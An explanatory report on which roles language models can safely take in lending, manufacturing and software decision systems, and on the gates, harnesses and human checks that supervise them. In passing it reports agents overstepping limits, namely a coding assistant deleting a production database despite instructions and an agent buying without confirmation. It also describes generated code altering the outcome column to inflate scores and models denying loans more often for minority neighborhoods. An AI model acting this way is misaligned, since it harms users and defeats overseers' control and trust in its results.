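# Which roles language models can safely take in decision systems, and what supervision they need

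## Decision systems and the places a language model can take in them

A decision system turns data about a case into an action and records what it did. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse loans, card companies to stop suspicious payments, and manufacturers to reorder stock. The term covers the raw data, the quantities computed from them, the predictive model, the rule that turns a prediction into an action, and the stored record. Firms ran these systems long before language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could do useful work in them. A language model can now do some of the work in nearly every part, either while engineers are building the system or while the system is handling live cases. The supervision the model needs depends heavily on when it is used.

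### One loan application from start to finish

Suppose someone applies online for a $10,000 personal loan. (All figures for this applicant are invented.) The lender begins with raw data: the application form, proof of identity and income, and a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of how people repay their debts. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), a manual chapter from the US agency that insures bank deposits, lists similar documents among the records a credit card lender typically keeps.

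A program then computes features from the raw data. Features are quantities that a predictive model can take as input, such as the ratio of debt to income. This applicant earns $4,500 a month and pays $1,350 a month on existing debts, so the ratio is 30%. Another common feature is credit utilization, the share of available credit in use. The applicant owes $4,200 on a credit card, but the card's issuer has not reported the credit limit to the bureau. The program instead uses the highest balance ever recorded on the card, $6,000, and calculates a utilization of 70%. The real limit is $15,000, so the real utilization is 28%. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter whose text dates from March 2007, describes this substitution and warns that it can inflate the ratio and lower the score.

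The features go into a scoring model, which ranks applicants by risk. To build a traditional one, a modeler collects past accounts that went well and past accounts that went badly, normally at least 1,000 of each according to the FDIC, along with about 750 rejected applications. Statistical analysis narrows hundreds of candidate characteristics down to a small group that predicts repayment, and each possible value of those earns a number of points. Someone independent of the design tests the result before the lender uses it. Here is how the applicant fares on a made-up scorecard, next to the average for people who only just pass:

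| Feature | Applicant's value | Points | Average points of those who just pass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt to income | 30% | 45 | 42 | +3 |
| Credit utilization | 70% | 15 | 48 | −33 |
| Time since last missed payment | 30 months | 55 | 60 | −5 |
| Age of oldest account | 6 years | 35 | 33 | +2 |
| Total | | 150 | 183 | −33 |

A rule turns the score into an action. This lender approves at 180 points or more, refuses below 160, and sends everyone in between to a human underwriter. The applicant has 150, so the system refuses the loan.

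Under US rules, the lender must now notify the applicant within 30 days of the completed application, and the notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the rule's text with commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, says that "you did not reach a qualifying score" is not enough. The reasons must describe factors that the system scored. One method the commentary accepts is the comparison in the table's last column, which finds the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who just passed. Here, that is credit utilization. A notice giving this reason would describe the system accurately, but the refusal would still be a mistake. With the real credit limit, the applicant would earn 70 points for utilization instead of 15, reach 205 and get the loan.

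Such simple arithmetic depends on each feature adding its points separately. Many lenders now use models that don't work this way, which makes it hard to give honest reasons for a score even without a language model. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025), in *AI's impact on banking*, report that a sample of 13 European banks relied mainly on models built from decision trees for credit scoring. In the widely used "gradient-boosted" models, which add up many small trees, the effect of high utilization can depend on payment history and the age of the credit file. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives a case in which the leading reason for an applicant's poor score changes with the group of borrowers chosen for comparison, even though the applicant's record and the model stay the same. There is also no single agreed test of whether a stated reason matches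 what a model did. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

The last part of a decision system is the record. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a consumer lender to keep the application, the information it used, the notice and the reasons for 25 months. If a computer decides only from items that someone typed in, keeping those items is enough. Anyone with the four feature values and the scorecard in use on that date can recompute the 150.

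### Language models, temperature and agents

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes all the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a lender asks a language model to decide on a loan application, the model generates the decision in the same way, with "approve" or "deny" as one of the tokens.

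Temperature controls how randomly the model picks. The software divides each score by the temperature *T* before converting the scores to probabilities, so a token's probability is proportional to e^(score/*T*). If "approve" has a score of 2, "deny" has a score of 1 and all other tokens are ignored, the model picks "approve" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At a temperature of zero, the model takes the most probable token. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) notes that even then the same input can produce different outputs, because numerical effects and the way servers group requests can change the result.

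An agent is a language model with tools. A surrounding program lets the model request functions, such as querying a database or sending an email. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until the task is finished. In the loan example, an agent might order the bureau report, ask the applicant for a missing payslip, enter the decision and release the money. A wrong token can then have effects outside the text. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite two incidents in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that an average success rate reveals little about such risks because it counts a deleted file and a formatting slip equally,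 as one failure each.

### Design time and run time

A language model has a design-time role when it helps to build the system and people check and freeze its output before the system is used on any applicant. It can propose features, such as "months since the last missed payment", and write the code that computes them. It can also write rules, such as one that sends scores between 160 and 179 to an underwriter. To help test how a set of loans would fare, it can write scenarios that describe a course of events, usually a bad one, such as unemployment doubling in a region where the lender has many customers. It can also draft the documentation that validators and auditors will read.

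In a run-time role, the model works on live cases. It may read documents, for example to extract monthly income from a photographed payslip. It may advise the underwriter by summarizing a file and recommending a decision. It may also draft the notice to the applicant, or decide the case itself.

A language model can often either do a job itself or write a program that does it. A lender that wants income figures from payslips can have a language model read every payslip, or have it write a program that extracts the figure from the common payslip formats, test the program and run only that. *LendNova* (2026) uses a language model to analyse raw credit-bureau data directly, in place of hand-built features. For notices, *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) distinguishes a model that puts an already computed ranking of factors into words from a model that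 infers the ranking itself. In the loan example, the "translator" receives "credit utilization, −33" and only has to phrase it. The "autonomous explainer" has to work out why the system refused the loan, and the obvious way to check its answer is to compute the table above, which makes the inference unnecessary.

Banks have adopted language models more in some of these roles than in others. In the European Central Bank's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), held between May and August 2025, none of the 13 participating banks reported using generative AI for credit scoring. They cited development time, cost and trustworthiness. In a February 2026 speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Machado (2026), an ECB representative on its supervisory board, said large banks were increasingly deploying it for IT work including coding, legal and document analysis, and front-line uses such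 as customer support. Later reports describe AI being used closer to the loan decision. Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) mentions credit underwriting among the newer uses, and PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. Such reports use "AI" loosely, though, and neither establishes that a language model is making the decision. An accounting adviser quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026) saw AI used mostly for legwork, such as refreshing credit scores and collateral values, while people still estimated the losses.

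A language model that makes decisions can treat applicants with the same finances differently depending on their neighborhood. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied and gave four language models two versions of each. The versions differed only in the neighborhood's relative income and minority share, and the researchers matched the neighborhoods closely on income. Across 8,373 such pairs, three of the four models denied the version from the minority neighborhood significantly more often. The widest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% for the same applicants in white neighborhoods. Mistral-7B showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it denied both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the minority one. Telling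 the models to ignore the neighborhood did not reliably help.

These were small open models, much weaker than what a bank could buy in late 2026, and the gaps may differ in size in stronger ones. But the mechanism is not limited to small models. A scorecard uses only the fields that someone has assigned points to, whereas anything in a language model's prompt may affect its answer. The minority share is easy to leave out of the prompt, but an address or an employer's name can carry some of the same information.

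### Four questions to ask of any role

Mandl and colleagues recommend giving a language model autonomy mainly where someone can check its output with less effort than the model took to produce it. Where checking is as hard as producing, the check depends on human judgment, and the model is in effect an assistant. An income figure is easy to check, because comparing it with a payslip takes seconds. A credit decision is much harder. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by the likelihood of serious delinquency over the following 24 months, so the evidence on an approved loan can take up to two years to arrive. If the loan is refused, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid.

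Mandl and colleagues advise asking, before giving a language model any run-time job, whether ordinary code would do, or whether the model could produce something at design time that people validate and then run deterministically. A lender can freeze a feature script or a scenario file this way before use, but not advice on a future applicant, whose file does not exist yet. Even if the lender fixes the prompt and the model version, it cannot see that advice in advance.

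An error in design-time work can affect more cases than one made at run time. The faulty substitute for a missing credit limit affects every applicant whose card issuer does not report limits, until someone notices, whereas a misread payslip harms one person. This counts only partly against design-time work, because run-time errors can also be widespread. The mortgage experiment found a bias across thousands of files that a reviewer would not have noticed in any one of them.

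It matters whether anyone can undo the action. A lender can delete a bad draft or reopen a refusal, though by then the applicant may have lost the car or the apartment. Money already paid out is harder to get back. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, adds the practical question of who can intervene.

Mandl and colleagues combine checking and undoing into a simple grid. Results that are easy to check and reversible can pass an automated test, while for results that are hard to check and irreversible they propose human approval or no language model at run time. Their scheme is conceptual, they work it out for software development, and nobody has yet measured whether it improves outcomes. For the loan example, a first attempt at answers might look like this:

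| Role | Cheaper to check than to produce? | Possible to freeze? | Reach of one error | Possible to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design: propose features | Partly; past accounts show predictive value, less so fairness | Yes | Every applicant scored with the feature | Easily before launch; later only by rescoring |
| Design: write rules or code | Usually, with test cases | Yes | Every applicant the code handles | Easily before launch; later only by rescoring |
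| Design: write scenarios | Hard; no true answer exists | Yes | The whole loan portfolio | Yes, until the lender acts on the test |
| Design: draft documentation | Partly; needs comparison with the code | Yes | Everyone who relies on it | Yes |
| Run: read documents | Yes, for single figures | No | One applicant, or all with that document type | Yes, until the decision |
| Run: advise | Seldom; a real check means rereading the file | No | One applicant, or a whole group if the error is a bias | Yes, until the underwriter acts |
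| Run: draft the notice | Yes, if the reasons are already computed | Partly | One applicant, or all with that reason | Only with a corrected notice |
| Run: decide | No | No | One applicant, or a whole group if the error is a bias | Refusals partly, payouts with difficulty |

Another lender could reasonably fill in the cells differently, and it is useful to find out why. A small change in design may alter a row. For example, if the language model writes a sentence for each possible reason in advance and a lawyer approves the sentences, drafting the notice becomes design-time work, and the lender can freeze all of it. Conversely, a model that is meant to advise is in effect deciding when the underwriter accepts every recommendation, even if the underwriter formally makes the decision. The ECB found that its 13 banks disagreed on what "human in the loop" means, and in some cases it meant only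 that a person would explain the decision if the customer asked.

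## Letting the model propose and tested code carry out

In most of the safer roles for a language model, the model interprets a request or proposes something, a gate checks the proposal, and ordinary software does the computing and takes the action. In the loan example, a model could read a figure from the payslip, a gate could compare it with the application form, and the scorecard would then produce the decision. The model's output may differ from run to run, but it has no effect until it passes the gate.

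### One question, step by step

Suppose a quality manager at a factory asks how many approved temperature-excursion deviations occurred last week. A deviation is a recorded departure from procedure, here because something got too warm or too cold. Bray, Green and colleagues (2026), in *From Question to Evidence*, use this question to show how much a single number can leave unclear. Two systems can both answer 17 after counting different things. "Last week" may mean the previous calendar week or the past seven days, and a query that links each deviation to its temperature readings may count a deviation with three readings three times.

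In their design, the question goes through these steps:

| Step | In the example | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| The manager asks | "How many approved temperature excursions last week?" | The wording |
| The model translates the wording into a fixed form | Count of deviations; temperature excursions; approved; previous calendar week | Ideally nothing, but the model can misread the question |
| A policy looks up the form | It selects an approved program, asks for clarification or refuses | Nothing |
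| The program runs | It filters the records by status, week and category, then counts distinct deviation numbers | Nothing, if the data are the same |
| The system returns the answer with its evidence | 17, the 17 records, and the versions of the data, policy and program | Only details such as the running time |

Engineers and domain experts build and test the programs beforehand from eight kinds of operation, such as filtering, joining, counting and ranking. The model neither writes the query nor chooses the program. Bray and colleagues prove that three of the eight are enough to answer any question that first-order logic can express about finite tables. The others add counting, ranking and so on, so the restriction limits the system little in principle. They also prove that the same interpreted request, run on the same data with the same versions of everything else, always returns the same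 answer and evidence. But this guarantee doesn't cover the interpretation itself. If the model wrongly takes "last week" to mean the past seven days, the system will return the same wrong count every time.

### The Deterministic Envelope

A question-answering system can keep the model on a very short leash. An agent that writes software needs room to try things out, and Mandl and colleagues describe how to give it that room. They call their approach Controlled Non-Determinism: the work may vary within a bounded part of a process, but a fixed rule decides whether its result counts. The bounded part is the Deterministic Envelope, which they write as

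*s*⁻ → *B* → *G* → *s*⁺

Here *s*⁻ is the accepted state at the start, *B* is the "variation space" in which the model works, *G* is the exit check, and *s*⁺ is the new accepted state. Before the run, people choose a set of conditions *C* and a function π that picks out the properties of a result that matter to later steps. *G* accepts a result *y* exactly when π(*y*) satisfies *C*. Two results are equivalent when π(*y*) = π(*y*′), even if they differ in other respects. The system also records the starting state, the path the model took, the outcome of the checks and the state it accepted.

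The worked example is a coding agent that must make a payment service reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). The gate has seven conditions. The new code must return a particular error for an invalid number, pass all existing tests, and use only approved outside libraries. It must add no security or quality warnings of medium severity or above, stay within one folder, and leave both the public interface and the acceptance tests unchanged. In one imagined run, the agent meets all seven conditions. In another, it writes working code with an unapproved library, and the gate rejects it. In a third, it writes quite different code that meets all seven and has the same π as the successful run, so the process treats the two as the same result. The agent has no write access to the tests or the list of libraries, since otherwise it could pass by changing the conditions.

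The example fits their preference for results that are easier to check than to produce, since running tests takes much less effort than writing the code.

A second language model can act as the approver where a person would otherwise have to judge the result. Mandl and colleagues warn that the gate itself then becomes probabilistic, and they leave open when such a gate can still contain the variation. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code already includes a classifier model among its possible checks on an action. Suppose the proposing model makes an error in 2% of cases and the approver misses one error in ten. If the misses are independent of what caused the errors, 0.2% of cases end in an undetected error. But if the errors come from ambiguous phrases that both models misread in the same way, the approver may miss nearly all of them.

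*VReAct* (2026) describes a partial remedy. A deterministic gate runs first, a model judges only what passes it, and the system returns no answer if it runs out of attempts. The model therefore cannot approve anything the gate has rejected, though its judgments about meaning are still probabilistic.

### What happened in tests

Bray and colleagues compared their design with agents that plan at run time, using synthetic manufacturing data and eleven tasks, such as ranking sites with ties and finding sites without any deviation. Three agents, built on the small open models Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Granite-4.1-8B, inspected the data and wrote their own database queries. In the fourth system, which used Bray and colleagues' design, Qwen3-8B only interpreted the question, and a fixed policy ran a program written in advance. Each system did 55 runs on questions in ordinary language and 55 on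 requests already in the fixed form, for 440 runs in total. An answer counted as exact only if it gave the right value and the right supporting records on the original database and on four altered ones, which included cases such as an empty population.

The fixed programs were exact in all 110 runs, and the agents in none of their 330. Of the agents' runs, 220 ended in rejection, 55 used up the budget of eight tool calls, and 55 produced a final query. Five of those queries found the correct 17 records on the original database, but they labeled the evidence wrongly and, on an empty population, returned no row instead of a zero.

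This result is less lopsided than it looks, because the researchers chose tasks for which approved programs already existed, and half of the 110 successful runs used no language model. The evidence that interpretation works therefore comes from the other 55 runs, on eleven tasks. The agents also used much weaker models than a company could buy in 2026. The researchers all work at the AI lab of MasterControl, which sells quality-management software. They say larger models, different prompts, bigger budgets or formal verification might do better, and they caution against generalizing the result beyond the setup they tested. The runs on fixed requests are more persuasive, because the agents received the exact meaning of the question and still produced no exact answer in 165 attempts, so misunderstanding can't be the explanation.

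A stronger model did well at planning in a different setting. Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson (2026), in *DUCTILE*, tested an agent at GKN Aerospace, a maker of jet engine components that employs the first author. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6. It read the company's written procedure, inspected the input files and wrote a processing script, while verified engineering tools did the calculations. Its task was to prepare new data on the forces acting on a turbine structure. Four things had changed since the previous delivery:

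- The file format was YAML instead of JSON.
- The units were imperial instead of metric.
- Some points on the structure had new names, "right" and "left" instead of "starboard" and "port".
- A separate instruction said to multiply all forces in one direction by 1.04.

An ordinary script would have failed on the format. Even with the format fixed, it could have got the units and the correction wrong without raising an error. The agent handled all four changes in all ten runs. Two engineers also used the agent, one delegating the whole task and the other checking every step, and got identical output.

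All ten runs succeeded, but they repeated a single scenario, and ten successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 74%. A run passed if its numbers matched a reference and a second copy of Opus 4.6 approved the script. A human expert agreed with that judge every time, but since all ten scripts were correct, this doesn't show that the judge would have caught a bad one. The company also had to expand its written procedures to include steps that experienced engineers knew but nobody had recorded.

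Pradas-Gómez and colleagues set twelve requirements for agents of this kind. The central one is a "deterministic execution boundary", which means that engineering and safety calculations run in verified tools, and the model only coordinates those tools and writes code. Engineers must review the plans and sign off on the results. The agent must handle routine changes in formats, units and names without changes to the certified tools. Prompts, plans and tool calls must be open to inspection, every file must be traceable to the step that made it, and the logs must be detailed enough to diagnose a failure. The team must record versions so that it can reproduce a run or explain why it differed. It must also show that the agent is reliable in repeated runs, and test again after any change. The other three requirements concern confidential data, simple connections between agent and tools, and clear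 documentation.

This boundary is looser than the one in the MasterControl design. The agent writes new code for each task, so the engineer is the main check and has to notice if the factor of 1.04 is missing.

Dhage (2026), in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, examined which restrictions make an agent's behavior repeatable. A harness is the program around an agent that controls what it can do next. Dhage, an independent researcher, gave two open models two synthetic tasks: calculating expected losses on 12 loans, four of them deliberately invalid, and classifying ten clauses of a contract. The first harness fixed the order of steps, allowed one tool per step, checked each output and limited retries. A second version also made the model submit its plan as a list of steps and tools, which software checked before any tool ran. The table shows the share of runs, out of 100,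 whose full record exactly matched the most common one:

| Task and model | No harness | First harness | With plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses, Qwen-2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses, Gemma-3-27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first harness made repeatability worse on the contract task because of how the study measured it. The tool calls and final outputs were already nearly identical across runs, but the wording of the plan varied, such as "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another. The plan check removed this variation, partly because the system then logged the validated list instead of the model's own text. Task success was at least 97% throughout. The study is therefore better evidence for checking which part of a record varies than for the claim that plan checks make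 agents safer. With the check, Qwen ran 14–25% faster than with no harness, while Gemma ran 41–47% slower.

### Having the model write the algorithm once

A model can also finish its work before the system handles its first case. In *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a team mostly from the company XY.AI Labs had a model write code once. The code could go into use only if it passed automated checks of security, syntax, execution and accuracy. On 400 tasks that required choosing the right function and filling in its inputs, 96% succeeded, and the accuracy check caught the other 16 before deployment. A script that computes features for a credit model is likewise code that is fixed before use.

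Code like this usually carries out a rule that people have already specified. Baek (2026), in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, tested whether a model can devise the rule itself. (OR is operations research, the mathematics of running things efficiently.) In one problem, a shop reorders a product. Deliveries take several periods, unsold stock costs money, and customers who find the shelf empty buy elsewhere. The model received a mathematical description of the problem, with broad ranges for the parameters, and up to an hour of computing time. The program it returned had to work for any shop within those ranges without calling a language model.

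The strongest model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, wrote a program that orders

*q* = min{*q̄*, max(0, *T* − *m* − *γ*√*v*)}

where *q̄* is the largest permitted order, and *m* and *v* are the estimated mean and variance of the stock left just before the delivery arrives. The program finds the target *T* and the coefficient *γ* for each shop by simulation. In Baek's later fits *γ* was always negative, so the rule orders more when future stock is uncertain. With *γ* at zero it is a policy already in the literature, and the extra term lowered costs by about 0.45% on average.

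On the 19 test cases of this problem, the program's costs were on average 1.27% below those of the best method in the paper that supplied the cases. Baek tried ten classes of inventory, queueing and product-assortment problems, with 3,440 cases in all. In every class, the average result was better than the best comparison method or within 0.1% of it. The result for one assortment class is weaker evidence, because all 628 of its cases had a special structure that makes them easy to solve exactly. The inventory programs also beat the tuned benchmarks on every new case with different parameters, which makes it less likely that the model had memorized the published cases.

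Some of the programs the models wrote performed badly. When Baek asked for one program to cover all queueing networks, it produced costs 98% above the optimum on a small network where the narrower program had been practically optimal. gpt-5.1, released less than eight months before gpt-5.6-sol, wrote an inventory program whose costs were 30–79% above the optimum on six small cases. Its program for one queueing network failed to keep the system stable. Even with gpt-5.6-sol, three of 100 repeated requests produced defective programs.

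A company can catch such failures before they do harm by simulating what a reordering rule would cost and, for small cases, comparing the result with the best possible one, found by an exact method. The arrangement therefore suits stock orders much better than lending, where nobody can simulate with confidence how refused applicants would have repaid. Baek also gave the model the exact costs and distribution of demand. A real shop has to estimate these, and someone must first turn its situation into a mathematical problem.

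### Where the arrangement fails

If the model does that translation too, a tested solver can correctly solve the wrong problem. *SemOPT* (2026) separates errors that stop a program or leave it without a feasible solution from "semantic" errors, where the program runs and returns a value but describes the wrong problem. Semantic errors can be very common. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test on composite problems in which 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs had a feasible solution, but only 0.5% described the problem correctly. In *FrontierOR* (2026), missing or wrong constraints, such as a forgotten capacity limit, were Claude Opus 4.6's largest category of error, at 39.1%.

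Tested solvers still help models produce correct answers. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three models write programs for 100 scheduling, packing and similar problems. When the models wrote the whole search algorithm, 61–86% of the answers their programs returned were correct, compared with 84–93% when they only described the problem to an established solver. Asking for faster code could undo this benefit. DeepSeek-V3.2's share of correct answers when using the solver through Python fell from 84% to 68%, though the other two models' shares hardly changed. Wang and colleagues advise using the model mainly to state the problem and separately checking any shortcut it adds to the search.

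One way to look for a missing constraint is to change it and see whether the answer changes. The survey reports that this method raised the share of correct programs from 22.6% to 31.1% for a Claude Opus model, though most were still wrong. A lender can similarly double a test applicant's debts and check that the debt-to-income ratio doubles.

Gates can also check the wrong things. Trooskens and colleagues illustrate their design with an insurer deciding whether to pay for a GLP-1 drug. A model extracts facts from the patient's chart, and fixed code approves the request if the patient has type 2 diabetes, or has a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and other treatments have already failed. The specification requires a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100. But the main program printed in the paper checks only the patient's A1C, a measure of blood sugar that the approval rule never uses.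 Unless the extraction step contains the BMI check, a misplaced decimal point that turns 27.0 into 270 could get a request approved. A range check also wouldn't catch the model misreading "no history of diabetes" as a diagnosis.

The IBAN example also has a gap, as Mandl and colleagues acknowledge. Neither the requirement nor the tests specify whether to accept lowercase letters, so two runs can both pass the gate but treat the same customer differently. Checking only for the right answer can also let through a program that is too slow to use. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, found a correct program by GPT-5.5 that needed about 236 times as much solver time as an expert's version.

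Requests that no approved program covers are another difficulty. In the MasterControl design, the system asks for clarification or refuses. Mandl and colleagues likewise want agents to be able to stop and ask for review, because forcing a result encourages guessing. This works only if the system recognizes that a request is not covered. If a manager asks which deviations nearly led to a recall, the model might translate this into the nearest supported question, such as how many deviations there were. The MasterControl experiment can't show how often this happens, since all eleven tasks had an approved program. The share of real questions that the approved programs would cover is also unknown, as is the cost of adding more.

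Fixed code is also brittle, as the changed files at GKN show. Trooskens and colleagues measured the effect on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors. Code that searched for fixed text patterns got 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number and the total, right. A model that handled each invoice directly got 80.0% right, and so did fixed code that called the model only to read the fields. The company can therefore keep the order of steps and the rules in tested code without losing accuracy on those fields. But one key field in five is still wrong, and the code will process the error as normal unless a check catches it.

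## Feature engineering

Feature engineering means choosing and computing the input variables, or features, that a predictive model uses. A language model can help because it can interpret column names. Given "monthly_income" and "monthly_debt", it can suggest dividing one by the other, whereas older automatic tools try mathematical combinations regardless of what the columns mean. In this design-time role, the language model only proposes features, which are kept or dropped based on a score on past cases. However, a feature can improve the score and still be useless for new applicants, impossible to compute for them, or discriminatory.

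### The loop

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, introduced CAAFE (context-aware automated feature engineering), the method from which most later ones descend. It works like this:

1. A program writes a prompt with a description of the dataset, the name and type of each column, the share of missing values and ten sample rows.
2. The language model replies with a few lines of Python that compute a new feature, and a comment on why it should help.
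3. A script runs the code on the training data and on the validation data, which are past cases held back from training.
4. The program retrains the predictive model with the new feature and scores it on the validation data.
5. If the validation loss falls (in CAAFE, if accuracy and a ranking score improve on average), the feature stays. Otherwise the program drops it. The language model sees the result and makes its next proposal.

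CAAFE goes through ten rounds. About 7% of the proposals contained faulty code, which the model corrected after seeing the error message.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LATTEArena*, write the task as an optimization on two levels:

*φ̂* = argmin over *φ* of *L*(*θ̂*(*φ*), *V*(*φ*)), where *θ̂*(*φ*) = argmin over *θ* of *L*(*θ*, *T*(*φ*))

Here *φ* is a set of added features, and *θ* is the predictive model's parameters, such as the points on a scorecard. *T*(*φ*) and *V*(*φ*) are the training and validation data with those features added, and *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The inner level is ordinary training, which finds the parameters with the lowest loss on the training data for a given set of features. The outer level compares sets of features by the trained model's loss on the validation data. The language model searches the outer level by proposing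 one *φ* after another. Neither level uses the third part of the data, the test set, so it can be used to measure how well the chosen features work on cases that did not influence the choice.

With GPT-4, CAAFE raised the average AUC on 14 datasets from 0.798 to 0.822. (AUC is the probability that a predictive model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gets 0.5.) More than three-quarters of that gain came from one dataset of finished tic-tac-toe games, where GPT-4 could use the rules of the game to write code that counts completed lines. On credit-g, a public dataset of 1,000 German loan customers, the AUC rose from 0.7824 to 0.7832, a much smaller change than the variation between random splits of the data.

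In *Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features for Tabular Data*, Küken, Purucker and Hutter (2024) had four language models create features for 27 datasets by choosing from 21 operations. They compared the models' choices with those of OpenFE, a tool that generates a huge number of candidate features and prunes them. Five operations, four of them basic arithmetic, made up 94% of GPT-4o-mini's features. OpenFE most often ranked a value within a group, which in lending could mean comparing an applicant's credit utilization with that of others in the same line of work. Features from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-1.5-flash made predictions worse on average, while OpenFE's features improved them on 21 of the 27 datasets.

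OpenFE may have had an unfair advantage. *How Usable is Automated Feature Engineering for Tabular Data?* (Schäfer, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) classifies it as a tool that uses the test rows, though not their outcomes, to build features. The language models in the comparison are also long out of date. A lender may prefer simple features anyway, because it has to explain them in refusal notices.

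### From validation gain to real gain

LATTEArena, published in June 2026, compares such methods under the same conditions. Hao and colleagues split 15 published methods into components, such as the prompting style, the search strategy, the record of earlier attempts that the model sees, and the output format. The main options for these four alone would give 500 combinations. They left out those that fit together badly or cost too much, ran the 24 they kept on 16 datasets, two of them about credit, and published over 4,000 logs. Most runs used GPT-4o, with smaller comparisons on DeepSeek-V3.1, o4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may well propose better features.

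For each dataset, three-fifths of the rows went into training, one-fifth into validation and one-fifth into the test set. Hao and colleagues measured the gain over using no added features in three ways. Two were the accuracy of a random forest, which lets many decision trees vote, on the validation set and on the test set. The third was test accuracy inside AutoGluon, an "AutoML" tool that automatically trains and combines many kinds of predictive model. These are averages over the nine smaller classification datasets, in percentage points:

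| Configuration | Validation gain | Test gain | Gain inside AutoML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated refinement of each formula | 3.55 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| Evolutionary search | 3.23 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Simple prompting, formulas as output | 2.74 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| One model proposes code, another criticizes | 2.17 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| autofeat, an older tool with no language model | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

The configuration with the highest validation gain kept about a fifth of it on the test set and made the AutoML system slightly worse. It was not unusual in this. Of the 22 language-model configurations with results, 14 made the AutoML system worse, and the best added 0.13 points, less than autofeat did. (On regression tasks, where the aim is to predict a number, autofeat didn't help at all.)

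Hao and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, in which the search tailors the features to one small validation set and to the one predictive model used for scoring. Credit-g has 1,000 rows, of which 200 are in the validation set, so a single changed prediction moves accuracy by half a percentage point. If a useless feature changes the validation score by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten such features will seem to add about 1.5 points on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5, although none of them adds anything on new cases. The refinement configuration searched especially hard, with the language model revising its formula ten times against the validation score in each of ten rounds.

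Larger datasets help separate the two kinds of tailoring. On two datasets with more than 100,000 rows each, the same configuration gained 2.40 points in validation, 2.50 on the test set and 0.06 inside AutoML. With that much data, the features were no longer fitted to quirks of particular rows, but they still helped the random forest much more than the AutoML system. AutoGluon's stronger models can probably find the same patterns in the raw columns. On a dataset of a million poker hands, Python features added 26 points to the random forest's test accuracy in one configuration and nothing to AutoGluon's. A lender should therefore measure the gain with the predictive model it will use.

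Refinement and evolutionary search also used roughly ten times as many tokens and ten times as much time as simple prompting. When Hao and colleagues gave simple prompting the same number of tokens as the refinement configuration, it reached a higher validation gain.

The output format affected speed, output length and reliability. The configurations used plain language, Python code, or a compact notation that puts the operation last, such as "debt, income, ÷". Compared with plain language, the compact notation took 36% less time in the simple-prompting group and used 81% fewer output tokens, while Python output was about two and a half times as long. The share of outputs that ran without an error was lowest for Python and reached 99% for two refinement configurations. Some Python failures came from code that referred to columns that did not exist. In others, the code altered the outcome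 it was supposed to help predict, which raised the score. The script that computes features should therefore have no access to the outcome column.

Leaving the sample rows out of the prompt reduced the validation gain by only 3%. This matters to a lender because its sample rows would contain real customers' data.

Companies may also find much of the published software hard to use. Schäfer and colleagues examined 53 methods for automated feature engineering, most of which do not use a language model. Twenty-six had no public code, the researchers could run fewer than a third, and none let the user limit both time and memory. They could not get CAAFE to work.

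### People, formulas and text

Newer methods limit the language model's role in the search. *Human-LLM Collaborative Feature Engineering for Tabular Learning* (Li, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) has it propose 15 candidate features per round but not choose among them. A small neural network, trained on the results so far, estimates each candidate's gain *μ* and the uncertainty *σ* of that estimate. The program picks the candidate with the highest *μ* + √*β*·*σ*, where *β* sets the weight given to uncertainty, so it can choose a promising but untested candidate over a safe one. It asks a person to compare the top two only if the ranges of their estimated gains overlap and the possible gain outweighs the effort of answering.

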